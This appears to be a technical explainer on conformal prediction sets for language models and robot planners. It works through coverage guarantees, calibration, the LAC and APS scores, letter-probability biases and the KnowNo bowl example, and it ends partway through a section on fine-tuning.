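# Prediction sets with coverage guarantees for language models: written by the model or computed from token probabilities

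## Prediction sets, coverage and calibration

A prediction set is a set of candidate answers that a model returns in place of a single answer. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the correct answer. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and others introduced in 1999, uses labelled examples to hold coverage at a level the user chooses beforehand. It works with any model that can score candidate answers, and researchers have since applied it to large language models, including some that plan a robot's next action.

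*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a person telling a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. The instruction could refer to either bowl, and a metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire. A planner that returns only its best guess will pick a bowl and proceed, whereas one that returns both options gives the robot a reason to stop and ask.

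There are two ways to get such a set from a language model. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token it could produce next. If the possible next steps are labelled A to E, software can read the probability of each letter and keep the steps whose letters have high enough probabilities, which gives a probability set. Alternatively, someone can ask the model which steps might be right, and the model writes a verbalised set, such as "[A, C]". It may also add a verbal confidence to each member, such as "80%". Ren and colleagues tried both on robots, with the probability set as part of their own system, KnowNo, and the verbalised set as one of the methods it was compared with.

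High coverage is easy to get if sets can be any size. Suppose the right answer is always in the candidate pool, meaning the options available before any selection. A set that contains the whole pool then always covers the right answer, but it doesn't narrow the robot's options. Returning the whole pool in nine cases out of ten and an empty set in the tenth gives exactly 90% coverage, and is no more useful. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) therefore also considers efficiency, which means that sets should be small on the whole, and smaller for easy cases than for hard ones.

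Neither a probability set nor a verbalised set has guaranteed coverage by default, because the model's probabilities and its written list can both be wrong. Conformal prediction corrects this by checking the model's performance on examples with known answers.

### Split conformal prediction

The user first chooses an error level ε (α in many papers), the share of misses they will accept, so the target coverage is 1 − ε. Nearly everyone uses the version of the method called split conformal prediction, which keeps the data for building the model separate from the data for setting the threshold. It has four steps.

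1. Fix the whole pipeline: the model, the prompt, the way the candidates come about, and a nonconformity score, which is a number that is large when a candidate fits the input badly. A common choice is one minus the candidate's probability.
2. Collect N fresh cases with known answers, the calibration set. Run each through the pipeline and record the score of its correct answer. The scores of the wrong candidates play no part here.
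3. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". This is the threshold, q̂.
4. For each new case, score every candidate and keep those that score q̂ or less.

An older and more general form, full conformal prediction, needs no separate calibration set, but it retrains the model once for every possible answer to every new question, which is infeasible for a large language model.

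The pipeline has to be final before anyone looks at the calibration answers. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) includes an exercise on this mistake, in which a user measures the error of two models on the calibration set, keeps the better one and computes its threshold from the same data. The coverage guarantee then no longer holds. The user chose that model partly because it happened to do well on those N cases, so their scores are a little too good and the threshold is a little too low. The new case didn't influence the choice, so its score doesn't have this bias. The same problem arises when someone tries thirty prompts on the calibration set and keeps the one with the smallest sets. The simple remedy is to tune on other data.

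### Why the coverage holds

The proof assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a shuffled pile are also exchangeable, although they are not independent, since each draw changes what remains.

Suppose the N calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. The pipeline treats all N+1 cases identically, so the scores of their correct answers are also exchangeable. Assume for now that no two scores are equal. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N+1 because, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) puts it, "the test point has no special status amongst the calibration data".

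Now write k for ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉. The correct answer to the new case gets into the set if its score is no larger than the kth smallest calibration score, which is the same as saying that it ranks among the k smallest of all N+1. Since every rank is equally likely,

P(correct answer in the set) = k / (N+1) = ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉ / (N+1) ≥ 1 − ε.

Ties can only raise the coverage, because the rule keeps candidates that equal the threshold. Without ties, coverage exceeds the guaranteed 1 − ε by at most 1/(N+1), which is small when N is large.

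The N+1 counts the calibration cases plus the new one, and leaving it out can lower coverage below the target. With N = 20 and ε = 0.10, the correct formula gives ⌈21 × 0.9⌉ = 19, so the threshold is the 19th smallest score. By the rank argument, it covers a new case with probability 19/21, just over 90%. The 18th smallest score would cover 90% of the calibration cases, but it would cover a new case with probability only 18/21, or about 86%. With N = 8 and ε = 0.10, the formula requires the 9th smallest of eight scores, so there are too few cases to guarantee 90% coverage with a finite threshold. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) handles this by adding an infinite score to the list before taking the quantile. The threshold is then infinite, and the set contains every candidate.

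Coverage holds even if the model is overconfident or bad at the task, because the proof does not depend on the quality of the scores. Poor scores make the sets larger. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. Each set is then a random sample of the possible answers, just large enough to reach the required coverage. With five options and ε = 0.10, the sets contain about 4.5 options on average.

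Ren and colleagues ran into a milder version of this. With a target success rate of 85%, their system chose correct plans in 87% of cases using Google's PaLM-2L model and asked a person for help in 67%. They then swapped in OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a worse model for the task because it favoured the option letters D and E over A and B. The success rate was again 87%, but the help rate rose to 86%.

Exchangeability is usually the problematic assumption. If someone calibrates a robot in one kitchen and then moves it to another, the new cases come from a different source and the rank argument no longer applies. Campos and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic for many language applications, because a model generates each token based on the ones before it. This objection is weaker when each case is a whole instruction with its list of options, as in the bowl example, but it applies again when a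 robot takes several steps in a row and its own actions affect what it sees next. In their experiments, Ren and colleagues drew the calibration cases at random from a distribution of scenarios they had specified, so exchangeability held by design, but it isn't guaranteed in someone's home.

Campos and colleagues report a bound that Barber and others proved in 2023 for a weighted version of the method. Coverage falls short of 1 − ε by at most a weighted sum over the calibration cases, where each term measures how much the joint distribution would change if that case were swapped with the new one. Small drift therefore lowers coverage only slightly, but one rarely knows how large the drift is.

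### The two bowls, with numbers

A calibration set of 19 cases is too small for real use but convenient for arithmetic. Suppose the scores of the 19 correct answers (invented here, and already in order) are

0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.36, 0.40, 0.45, 0.52, 0.58, 0.63, 0.68, 0.74, 0.79, 0.91.

With ε = 0.10 the required position is ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.79. By the rank argument, coverage on a new case is 18/20, exactly 90%. The prediction set keeps every candidate that scores 0.79 or less. Since the score is one minus the probability, these are the candidates with a probability of at least 0.21.

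The invented scores were chosen to give a cut-off of 0.21, the value Ren and colleagues use in their published figure of the bowl example. In that figure, the model has proposed four next steps.

| Next step | Probability | Nonconformity score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.44 | 0.56 | yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.41 | 0.59 | yes |
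| Put the plastic bowl in the recycling bin | 0.08 | 0.92 | no |
| Put the metal bowl in the landfill bin | 0.03 | 0.97 | no |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person wants, and the person replies that they want the plastic one. The four probabilities add up to 0.96, and the rest presumably belongs to a fifth option that KnowNo always appends, "an option not listed here". The figure in the original paper labels 0.21 as the "quantile", but in the paper's formulas the quantile q̂ is a nonconformity score and the cut-off on the probability is 1 − q̂, so a cut-off of 0.21 corresponds to q̂ = 0.79.

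A larger ε raises the cut-off on the probability and can shrink the set. At ε = 0.05, the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores, 0.91, so the cut-off drops to 0.09. The set still holds the two microwave options, and the recycling bin is only just outside. At ε = 0.04, the formula requires a 20th score, which does not exist, so the set includes every option. At ε = 0.30, the threshold is the 14th score and the cut-off is 0.42. Only the plastic bowl stays in the set, two points above the cut-off, and the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. At ε = 0.40, the cut-off is 0.55, no option reaches it and the set is empty. An empty set counts as a miss, so for a user who tolerates 40% misses, some of those misses will be empty sets.

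The probabilities stayed the same throughout. The user's tolerance for error and the calibration scores determined a cut-off, which the robot used with the probabilities to decide whether to act or ask.

### Coverage with one particular calibration set

The 90% in the example is an average over which new case turns up and which 19 cases went into the calibration set. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. Someone who deploys a robot collects one calibration set, computes one threshold and uses it for thousands of instructions. If the 19 cases happened to be easy, the threshold is too low for all those instructions. Ren and colleagues point out that getting the marginal guarantee for each new case separately would require a fresh calibration set each time.

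For independent draws from one source there is an exact description of how far the coverage of a single calibration set can stray. Replace each score by the share of all possible cases that would score no higher. If there are no ties, these shares behave like N random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage that a threshold delivers in the long run is simply the share belonging to the threshold score, that is, the kth smallest of N such numbers. Its distribution is a standard one, the Beta distribution:

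coverage given the calibration set ~ Beta(N+1−v, v), where v = ⌊(N+1)ε⌋

and the brackets now mean "round down". The average of this distribution is at least 1 − ε, as it has to be. For N = 19 and ε = 0.10 it is Beta(18, 2), and the spread is uncomfortable. About one calibration set in twelve would produce a threshold whose true coverage is below 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 examples, with which a 90% target typically yields between 88% and 92%.

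A cautious user can use the formula to find the level that coverage will reach with, say, 99% confidence. Ren and colleagues do this with N = 400. If they calibrated at ε = 0.15, v would be 60, and a Beta(341, 60) variable exceeds about 0.81 with 99% probability. They could therefore be 99% confident of only 81% coverage, even though the average over calibration sets is 85%. To be 99% confident of at least 85% coverage, they have to calibrate at a stricter level, which works out to about ε = 0.11. This raises the threshold, makes the sets larger and leads to more questions for the person.

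The idea of a guarantee for one calibration set goes back to *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012), where "inductive" means "split". The paper also gives a simpler bound that needs no Beta tables: with confidence 1 − δ, the miss rate is at most ε + √(−ln δ / 2N). For N = 400 cases, ε = 0.15 and δ = 0.01, the added term is about 0.076, so the bound guarantees only 77% coverage. Vovk calls this bound somewhat crude. It guarantees four points less coverage than the Beta formula, which shows why Ren and colleagues preferred the Beta formula.

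More data narrows the gap. The spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many labelled cases. Labelling more cases is feasible for robot tasks. Ren and colleagues report that labelling took about an hour and a half for their single-step tasks and about four hours for 400 multi-step examples.

Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the stronger guarantee also needs a stronger assumption than exchangeability, which is enough for marginal coverage. The distribution of calibration scores must converge to the true score distribution as N grows. Independent draws ensure this, but exchangeable data may not.

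The same arithmetic helps in interpreting experiments, where measuring coverage on a limited number of test cases adds more noise. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for the combined effect of finite calibration and test sets. With 400 calibration cases, ε = 0.15 and 200 test cases (the number Ren and colleagues ran per setting in simulation), the standard deviation of measured coverage is about three percentage points. Measured coverage of 82% or 88% would therefore be consistent with the 85% target.

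### Coverage for each kind of case

Even with a perfect threshold, coverage is still an average over all the cases the robot will meet. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups, one making up 90% of the population and the other 10%. The sets always contain the right answer for the large group and never for the small one, so coverage is 90%, as promised. In Vovk's example, a predictor with a nominal error rate of 5% is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women, and he remarks that both could be unhappy with the 5% figure.

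A robot's prediction sets could contain the correct answer for 90% of instructions overall and still miss it for every instruction that involves heat. The rank argument doesn't rule this out, because it pools all cases regardless of kind. The most common score, the probability of each option, may make such gaps more likely. Thresholding on it gives the smallest sets on average if the probabilities are correct, but according to Angelopoulos and Bates it also tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups too often.

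Grouping cases by set size is particularly important here because the robot acts without asking when the set has a single member. Suppose that the sets contain the correct answer in 90 of 100 cases, and that the robot acts alone in 40. All ten misses could fall among those 40, so the robot would be wrong in a quarter of the cases that nobody checks, even though overall coverage would still be 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates propose measuring coverage separately for sets of one, two and more members and reporting the worst figure. This seems close to indispensable for a system that uses set size to decide when to ask.

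If the categories can be named in advance, one can sort the calibration cases by category and compute a separate threshold for each, as Vovk describes. The rank argument and the coverage guarantee then hold within each category, but each threshold is based on fewer cases. Ren and colleagues' kitchen scenarios, for example, come in seven types, from plain requests such as "Bring me a Coke" to unsafe ones such as the bowl. Dividing 400 calibration cases among seven types leaves about 57 for each, and at ε = 0.15 the standard deviation of the coverage rises from under two percentage points to about four and a half. At ε = 0.10, a category with fewer than nine cases gets no threshold, and its prediction sets contain every possible answer.

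Vovk shows that a method cannot usefully guarantee 90% coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the distribution of the data. If a method achieves this coverage for every possible distribution, then for almost any input with no appreciable chance of recurring, it must include each possible answer with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The average size of the set is then at least 1 − ε times the number of possible answers. With five options and ε = 0.10, that is 4.5 options, no better than random scores would give. This is roughly because the calibration set contains no other examples of that exact input, and without further assumptions the method cannot treat similar inputs as informative. The theorem strictly applies to inputs with zero probability, and an English sentence has a probability slightly above zero. But hardly any instruction will appear word for word, with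 the same objects on the counter, often enough in a calibration set of 400 for this difference to help.

Prediction sets can still guarantee coverage for a modest number of sensible categories, if each category has enough examples. Whoever runs the robot has to choose the categories, and no theorem determines which ones matter.

### Coverage is not calibrated confidence

The word "calibration" has a second meaning. A model's confidence numbers are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that, for example, seven in ten of the answers to which it assigns 70% are correct. Calibration in this sense is a property of the numbers attached to individual answers, whereas coverage is a property of sets. In conformal prediction, the calibration set is used only to fix the threshold q̂ and does not change the model's probabilities.

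Coverage and calibration can therefore occur separately. GPT-3.5 favored the letters D and E, which made its probabilities inaccurate, but the sets still reached their target coverage. Conversely, a model could answer every question of some kind with 60% confidence and be right 60% of the time. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would not help identify which answers were wrong or what else belonged in the set.

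If the entire list of probabilities is right, it can guarantee coverage without held-out examples. The rule is to add options, starting from the most probable, until their total passes 1 − ε. On the bowl scores, with ε = 0.10, the two microwave options total 0.85, so the set must also include the recycling bin, which brings the total to 0.93. Ren and colleagues tested this rule and found that it did not consistently reach the target coverage, as one would expect when nobody has checked the probabilities it relies on.

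Platt scaling and isotonic regression use held-out data to learn a curve that turns a model's raw scores into better estimates of the chance of being right. *Conformalized Answer Set Prediction for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2024) uses conformal sets instead, arguing that such corrections have no formal guarantee and depend heavily on the particular calibration data. The first objection is fair, but a conformal threshold depends on its calibration data too. The advantage of the conformal method is that the Beta formula shows how large that dependence is.

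A set also leaves out information that a good confidence number would include. The set {plastic bowl, metal bowl} looks the same whether the probabilities were 0.44 and 0.41 or 0.75 and 0.22, though a person might reasonably treat those cases differently. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the relationship between coverage guarantees and decision makers' goals as "murky". A doctor reading a set of five possible diagnoses may have no clear use for knowing that such sets contain the correct diagnosis nine times out of ten. The robot's case is simpler because its software needs the set only to choose between acting and asking, and the person asked can usually answer in a word.

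## Sets computed from token probabilities

The planner in the bowl example had one probability for each next step. A language model only gives probabilities for tokens, so the method has to convert those into a single number per option. The conversion largely determines how big the sets are, and so how often the robot has to ask.

### Why the probability of a sentence is a poor score

The obvious candidate is the probability of the whole sentence that describes the action. This is a product over its tokens:

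p(sentence) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(token k | all earlier tokens)

Each factor is at most 1, so longer sentences tend to be less probable. At 0.8 per token, a five-token instruction has a probability of 0.33 and a ten-token instruction 0.11, even if the model is equally sure of both actions.

A second problem is that the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same action. A planner could write "open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" or "put the sponge in the top drawer after opening it". Each sentence can then look less likely than a competing action that has only one natural phrasing. In principle, one could sample many sentences, group them by meaning and add up the probabilities in each group, but Ren and colleagues wanted a method that needed less computation.

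### Multiple-choice scoring

KnowNo turns the choice of a next step into a multiple-choice question. In the first prompt, the software shows the model a few example scenes with plausible next steps and requests four options for the new scene, all different in meaning. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E. In a second prompt, it gives the model the list and requests the letter of the correct option. It then reads the probability of each letter as the next token and divides it by the total for all five, so the resulting scores add up to 1.

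Each option is now represented by one token, so its length no longer affects its probability. Paraphrases don't split probability between them either, provided the model's four options differ in meaning. The fifth option covers everything the model failed to propose. Without it, the listed actions would receive all the probability even if every one of them was wrong. If the fifth option is in the prediction set and is the right one, the person tells the robot what to do instead.

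Ren and colleagues compared this with sentence scores in a simulation in which a robot arm moves blocks and bowls around a table. The model first wrote the options as usual. They then scored each option by its sentence probability, or by its perplexity, which averages over the tokens to correct for length:

perplexity = exp(−(1/k) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens))

The experiments applied conformal prediction to all three scores with ε = 0.15. The instructions were vague about an object's name or colour ("attribute"), a direction ("spatial") or the number of objects to move ("numeric").

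| Type of ambiguity | Variance in option length | Set size: letters | Set size: sentence probability | Set size: perplexity | Help rate: letters | Help rate: sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 1.52 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 18% | 32% |
| Spatial | 2.81 | 2.23 | 2.50 | 2.67 | 69% | 82% |
| Numeric | 8.51 | 2.17 | 4.06 | 4.06 | 79% | 100% |

Sentence scores did worst where the options varied most in length. For example, "a handful of receptacles" could mean two bowls or three, and naming three bowls takes a longer sentence. But perplexity, which adjusts for length by averaging over tokens, did no better than the raw product of token probabilities, so length can't be the only cause. Ren and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format also makes the model's confidence more accurate. Another cause may be that probability is split between paraphrases, which averaging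 doesn't correct.

Restricting the score to a few letters also keeps the set readable. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Kotla and Kotla, 2025) applied conformal prediction to Gemma-2B's entire vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. With a 90% target, the average set held 847 tokens. Filtering the vocabulary produced a much smaller set, but for "The capital of France is" it still included "the", "a" and "located" along with "Paris". These tokens are different ways to begin the continuation, so they reveal little about whether the model knows the capital.

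Dividing by the total can hide a badly designed prompt. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, measured how much of the next-token probability the option letters held before the division. For the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the letters held practically all of it with one prompt ending, 89% when the prompt ended in a stray space, and 26% with a third ending. Jais, a model built for Arabic, often answered Arabic questions with Arabic letters, so the Latin letters held only about half the probability. Counting the Arabic letters as well raised the share to 93%. Anyone building a probability set should check this share first, because the divided scores can look just as tidy when the letters held only a quarter of the probability.

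### Two rules for choosing the members

Suppose the five letters have probabilities 0.62, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, and the user wants 85% coverage. One rule adds options from most to least probable until their total passes 0.85. The first two reach only 0.82, so the set includes a third and the robot asks for help. Another rule keeps every option above a calibrated threshold. If that threshold is 0.21, only the first option stays and the robot acts.

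The comparison is slightly unfair to the first rule, which takes the model's probabilities at face value while the second has the benefit of calibration data. One can calibrate both. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, give the two nonconformity scores that researchers use most:

LAC score of option y = 1 − p(y)

APS score of option y = sum of p(y′) over all options y′ with p(y′) ≥ p(y)

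LAC (least ambiguous classifier) is the threshold rule from the bowl example. APS (adaptive prediction sets) is the cumulative rule with a calibrated stopping point.

| Option | Probability | LAC score | APS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| E | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Both scores then go through the usual calibration. If the APS threshold were 0.85, the set would contain A and B. It would exclude C, which has a score of 0.92, even though the uncalibrated rule included C to bring the total probability past 0.85. Many versions of APS count only a random fraction of an option's own probability, which brings coverage closer to the target.

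LAC gives the smallest average set of any method with the same coverage if the model's probabilities are the true ones, so that options given probability 0.2 are correct a fifth of the time. Ren and colleagues take this result from a 2019 theorem by Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman. Adding an option to a question's set makes the set one larger and raises the chance that it contains the correct answer by the option's probability. The way to reach 85% coverage overall with the smallest average set is therefore to add the most probable options first, whichever question they belong to, and stop when coverage reaches 85%. This amounts to using one probability cut-off for all questions.

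It also explains why LAC tends to have low coverage on hard questions, where adding any one option to the set raises coverage only slightly. APS spreads coverage more evenly across questions, but its sets are usually larger.

A model's probabilities aren't the true ones, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that LAC will produce smaller sets in practice, but it did in most of the tests that Machcha and colleagues ran. On AMBOSS, a set of clinical questions with between five and six options on average, they set a 90% coverage target and asked for an answer without step-by-step reasoning. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, LAC sets averaged 2.41 options and APS sets averaged 5.10. For Microsoft's much smaller phi-4, the averages were 3.31 and 3.46. Overconfidence probably explains the wide gap for GPT-4.1. If a model gives its top option a probability of 0.999, that option's APS score is 0.999 and the scores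 of all the other options fall between 0.999 and 1, so no threshold separates them well.

A robot asks one question whether its set has two options or five, so average set size isn't quite the right thing for it to minimise. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested rules designed to produce more single-option sets, using Llama-3.1-8B with a 95% target on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. A variant of APS that penalises large sets averaged 2.60 options, and 78% of its sets had more than one. A rule aimed purely at single-option sets averaged 2.63, but only 54% of its sets had more than one, so a robot using it would ask far less often.

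### Set sizes in question answering

Most of the evidence on probability sets comes from exam questions, which are easy to mark and already list their options. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran one of the early tests in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, using Meta's LLaMA-13B on 16 MMLU subjects. They averaged the probabilities of the answer letters over ten prompts, each with a different worked example, and set a 90% coverage target. Coverage was close to 90% in every subject. Sets were largest in subjects that were hard for the model, such as formal logic and college chemistry, and smaller in easy ones such as marketing.

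Two of their checks are directly relevant to robots. Single-member sets contained the right answer nearly 90% of the time in most subjects, so the misses were not concentrated in the cases where a robot would act alone. Calibrating on one subject and testing on another caused little trouble when the subjects were related, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge, but with a threshold calibrated on high school computer science, the sets contained the right answer for only about 83% of business ethics questions.

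More recent work includes harder questions and longer lists of options. In *Prune 'n Predict*, Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) added wrong answers to MMLU questions to make versions with 10 and 15 options. They also made multiple-choice questions from ToolAlpaca, a collection of tasks in which a model must pick the right software tool. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B alongside Mariya's, all using LAC on unadjusted probabilities. The target coverage was 95% for Llama-3 and 90% for the medical questions.

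| Source | Model and task | Options | Accuracy of top answer | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vishwakarma and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 4 | 64% | 95.8% | 2.56 |
| | | 10 | 55% | 96.1% | 5.53 |
| | | 15 | 52% | 95.4% | 7.69 |
| | Llama-3-8B, choosing a tool | 4 | 91% | 97.1% | 1.17 |
| | | 10 | 85% | 95.2% | 1.51 |
| | | 15 | 81% | 96.5% | 1.97 |
| Mariya | Qwen2.5-7B, English medical questions | 4 | 56% | 90.5% | 2.51 |
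| | Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic medical questions | 4 to 6 | 43% | 90.2% | 3.25 |
| | Jais 7B, English medical questions | 4 | 37% | 90.2% | 3.36 |
| | Jais 7B, Arabic medical questions | 4 to 6 | 31% | 90.1% | 3.63 |

Mariya ran 24 combinations of model, language, target and temperature setting, and in each one the average coverage over 100 random splits was within 0.6 percentage points of the target. But some of the sets were large. To reach 90% coverage on the English questions, Jais needed 84% of the options, only slightly less than the 90% a random selection would have needed. Qwen would have acted alone on about 30% of the English questions and 13% of the Arabic ones.

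More accurate models closely tend to produce smaller sets. The tool questions gave the most encouraging results for robotics, because choosing one of fifteen tools for a stated task is more like choosing a robot's next step than answering an anatomy exam is, and the average set held fewer than two answers. All the models in the table are small, and far more accurate ones exist as of late 2026. Their sets on the same questions should be smaller, but building them requires token probabilities, which may not be available.

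When a set had several members, Vishwakarma and colleagues also asked the model the same question again with only the options in that set. Llama-3's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 87.9% on the tool questions with 15 options, but it didn't improve on MMLU with four options.

### What distorts the letter probabilities

**Preference for certain letters.** GPT-3.5 favoured D and E, which raised its help rate in KnowNo, and many other models also prefer certain letters. Jais picked C for 49% of the English questions and 60% of the Arabic ones, although C was correct only about a fifth to a quarter of the time. Part of this preference came from the script. When Mariya counted only Latin letters, the share of C on Arabic questions dropped to 29% and the top answer changed for more than a third of the questions, yet accuracy stayed around 30%. Shuffling the options, as KnowNo does, prevents the bias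 from always favouring the same kind of action, but doesn't remove it from any one question, where the right action may still be assigned a letter the model tends to avoid. Averaging over several orders would cancel more of the bias but require more calls to the model.

**Overconfidence after training on human feedback.** During pretraining, a model does best by giving each next token the probability with which it actually occurs. Ren and colleagues cite this as a reason why letter probabilities may be approximately right. Later training on human feedback rewards answers that people like, whether or not the model keeps a sensible amount of probability on the alternatives.

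The measurements fit this account but don't prove it. LLaMA-13B, which was only pretrained, had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1% to 7%, depending on the subject. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was tuned for chat, had an average confidence of 95% on the English medical questions and answered 56% correctly. The two models were tested on different questions, and Mariya ran Qwen in a compressed form, so tuning may not be the only cause. Tuning also doesn't always make the sets worse. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM-2L with a version tuned to follow instructions, the average set in the kitchen tasks shrank from 2.22 to 1.86 options, and the help rate stayed at 67%.

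Overconfidence can force the threshold very low. Qwen gave its top answer a probability above 99% on 69% of the English questions, and about a third of those answers were wrong. The right answer therefore had a probability below 1% on nearly a quarter of all the English questions. A set with 90% coverage can miss only a tenth of cases, so the threshold has to be below 1%, and the robot's decision would depend on differences between tiny probabilities.

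**Temperature.** Temperature is a number T by which software divides the model's raw scores z before turning them into probabilities:

p(y) = exp(z(y)/T) / Σ exp(z(y′)/T)

A temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. Mariya fitted T on held-out questions and got large values for Qwen, 8.7 in English and 10.9 in Arabic. Temperature scaling removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error across the four pairings of model and language. The average set size stayed at 2.51 options in English and went from 3.25 to 3.26 in Arabic. It barely changed because temperature never changes the order of the options within a question, and conformal prediction had already adjusted the threshold to the overconfident scores.

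Scaling changes how options from different questions compare, so the mix of set sizes can shift. After scaling, Qwen returned every option on 25% of the English questions instead of 33%, but it also returned a single option less often, on 23% instead of 30%. A robot that asks for help unless its set contains a single option would therefore have asked more often with the better calibrated probabilities.

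The temperature has to be fixed before calibration, whatever its value. Kotla and Kotla report 72% coverage at a temperature of 0.05, against a target of 90%. A threshold recomputed for that temperature should have kept coverage near the target, so something in their procedure probably caused a mismatch between calibration and test. They also chose the temperature on the calibration set, a mistake that Angelopoulos and colleagues warn about in their exercise.

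Anyone running an open model can read the score of every token, but companies that sell access to closed models can hide some or all of these scores. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) obtained probabilities from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that returned only the 20 most likely tokens. It took the probabilities of the letters A to E for the first generated token and rescaled them.

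A letter that isn't among the 20 has no known probability. If the software treats that probability as zero, the letter's LAC score is 1, the worst possible. This hardly matters if it rarely happens to correct answers, but if it happens to more than a share ε of them, the threshold is 1 and every set contains every option. OpenAI doesn't release log-probabilities (the logarithms interfaces use to report token probabilities) for its reasoning models, so Machcha and colleagues had to leave models such as o4 out of one of their comparisons.

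Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the answer's probability is conditional on that text. If the reasoning ends by arguing for option B, the model will almost certainly answer B, even if the argument was weak. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) demonstrated this with models that answer questions about images. In a deliberately extreme test, the model reasoned and answered, then did both again with its earlier attempts still in context. After one such round, the probability of the answer was close to 1. In ordinary use, models tended to be more confident in an answer when their reasoning mentioned it more often, including when the answer was wrong.

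In the extreme case, this would make probability sets useless, because the scores would no longer show which questions are doubtful. Suppose the chosen letter always gets a probability of 1 and the others get 0. The LAC score of the correct answer is then 0 when the model is right and 1 when it is wrong. If the model is right often enough to meet the target, the threshold is 0, so each set has one member and the robot never asks. Otherwise, the threshold is 1, so each set contains every option and the robot always asks.

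Machcha and colleagues found that, with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1's accuracy on AMBOSS rose from 76% to 82%, but its LAC sets grew from 2.41 options to 5.11. GPT-4o's sets grew from 3.01 to 5.71, apparently the whole list of options. The paper doesn't give a cause, but the accuracy of the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 45% to 21% under the same prompt, which suggests that the software may have read the wrong token in some cases. The open models' sets showed no such jump. Switching on the "thinking" mode of Alibaba's Qwen models also made little difference on average, but that comparison includes Qwen2.5 models, which have no thinking mode.

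The mechanism is plausible and the demonstration on image questions is clear, but there is little direct evidence from today's strongest reasoning models, partly because their log-probabilities are hidden. KnowNo avoids the problem by asking for the letter immediately, but gives up whatever accuracy the reasoning would have added.

### Better scores for robot planners

The coverage guarantee holds with any score, so the way to ask fewer questions is to improve the score. Vishwakarma and colleagues did this without changing the language model. They trained a small neural network to compute new scores from the letter scores and the model's internal representation of the question. The training penalises large sets and departures from the target coverage, and the threshold is then set on separate calibration data. The average set became significantly smaller in 17 of 27 tests without a significant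 loss of coverage. In the best case, Gemma-2 with 15 tools, the average set size halved from 3.54 to 1.77. In another six tests the sets shrank but coverage also dropped significantly, usually from a level above the target. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with closed models.

LAP, a robot planner, multiplies each option's probability by an estimate, based on the scene, of how feasible the action is. In the bowl example, the model gave 0.44 to the plastic bowl and 0.41 to the metal one. If the feasibility estimates were 0.9 and 0.1, the products would be about 0.40 and 0.04. The calibration answers have to be rescored in the same way, so the old cut-off of 0.21 no longer applies. But the two products are far enough apart that a new cut-off could fall between them, and the robot could then use the plastic bowl without asking. If the feasibility estimates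 were often too low for correct actions, the robot would ask more often.

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, change the language model itself. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct plans raises the probability of the right action, but it takes no account of the sets that conformal prediction will later build. CoFineLLM adds a term for this. With B training examples in a batch, it minimises

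L = L_CE + λ · L_CP

L_CE = −(1/B) Σ log p_correct

L_CP = (1/B) Σ ψ · max(0, p_rival − δ)

Here p_correct is the probability of the right action, p_rival is that of the most probable wrong action, and δ is the probability cut-off. The factor ψ = 1/(1 + exp(−T(p_correct − δ))) is close to 1 if p_correct is above δ and close to 0 if it is below. It is a smooth curve, with steepness set by T, because training requires gradients. The weight λ was 0.1 in the main experiments.

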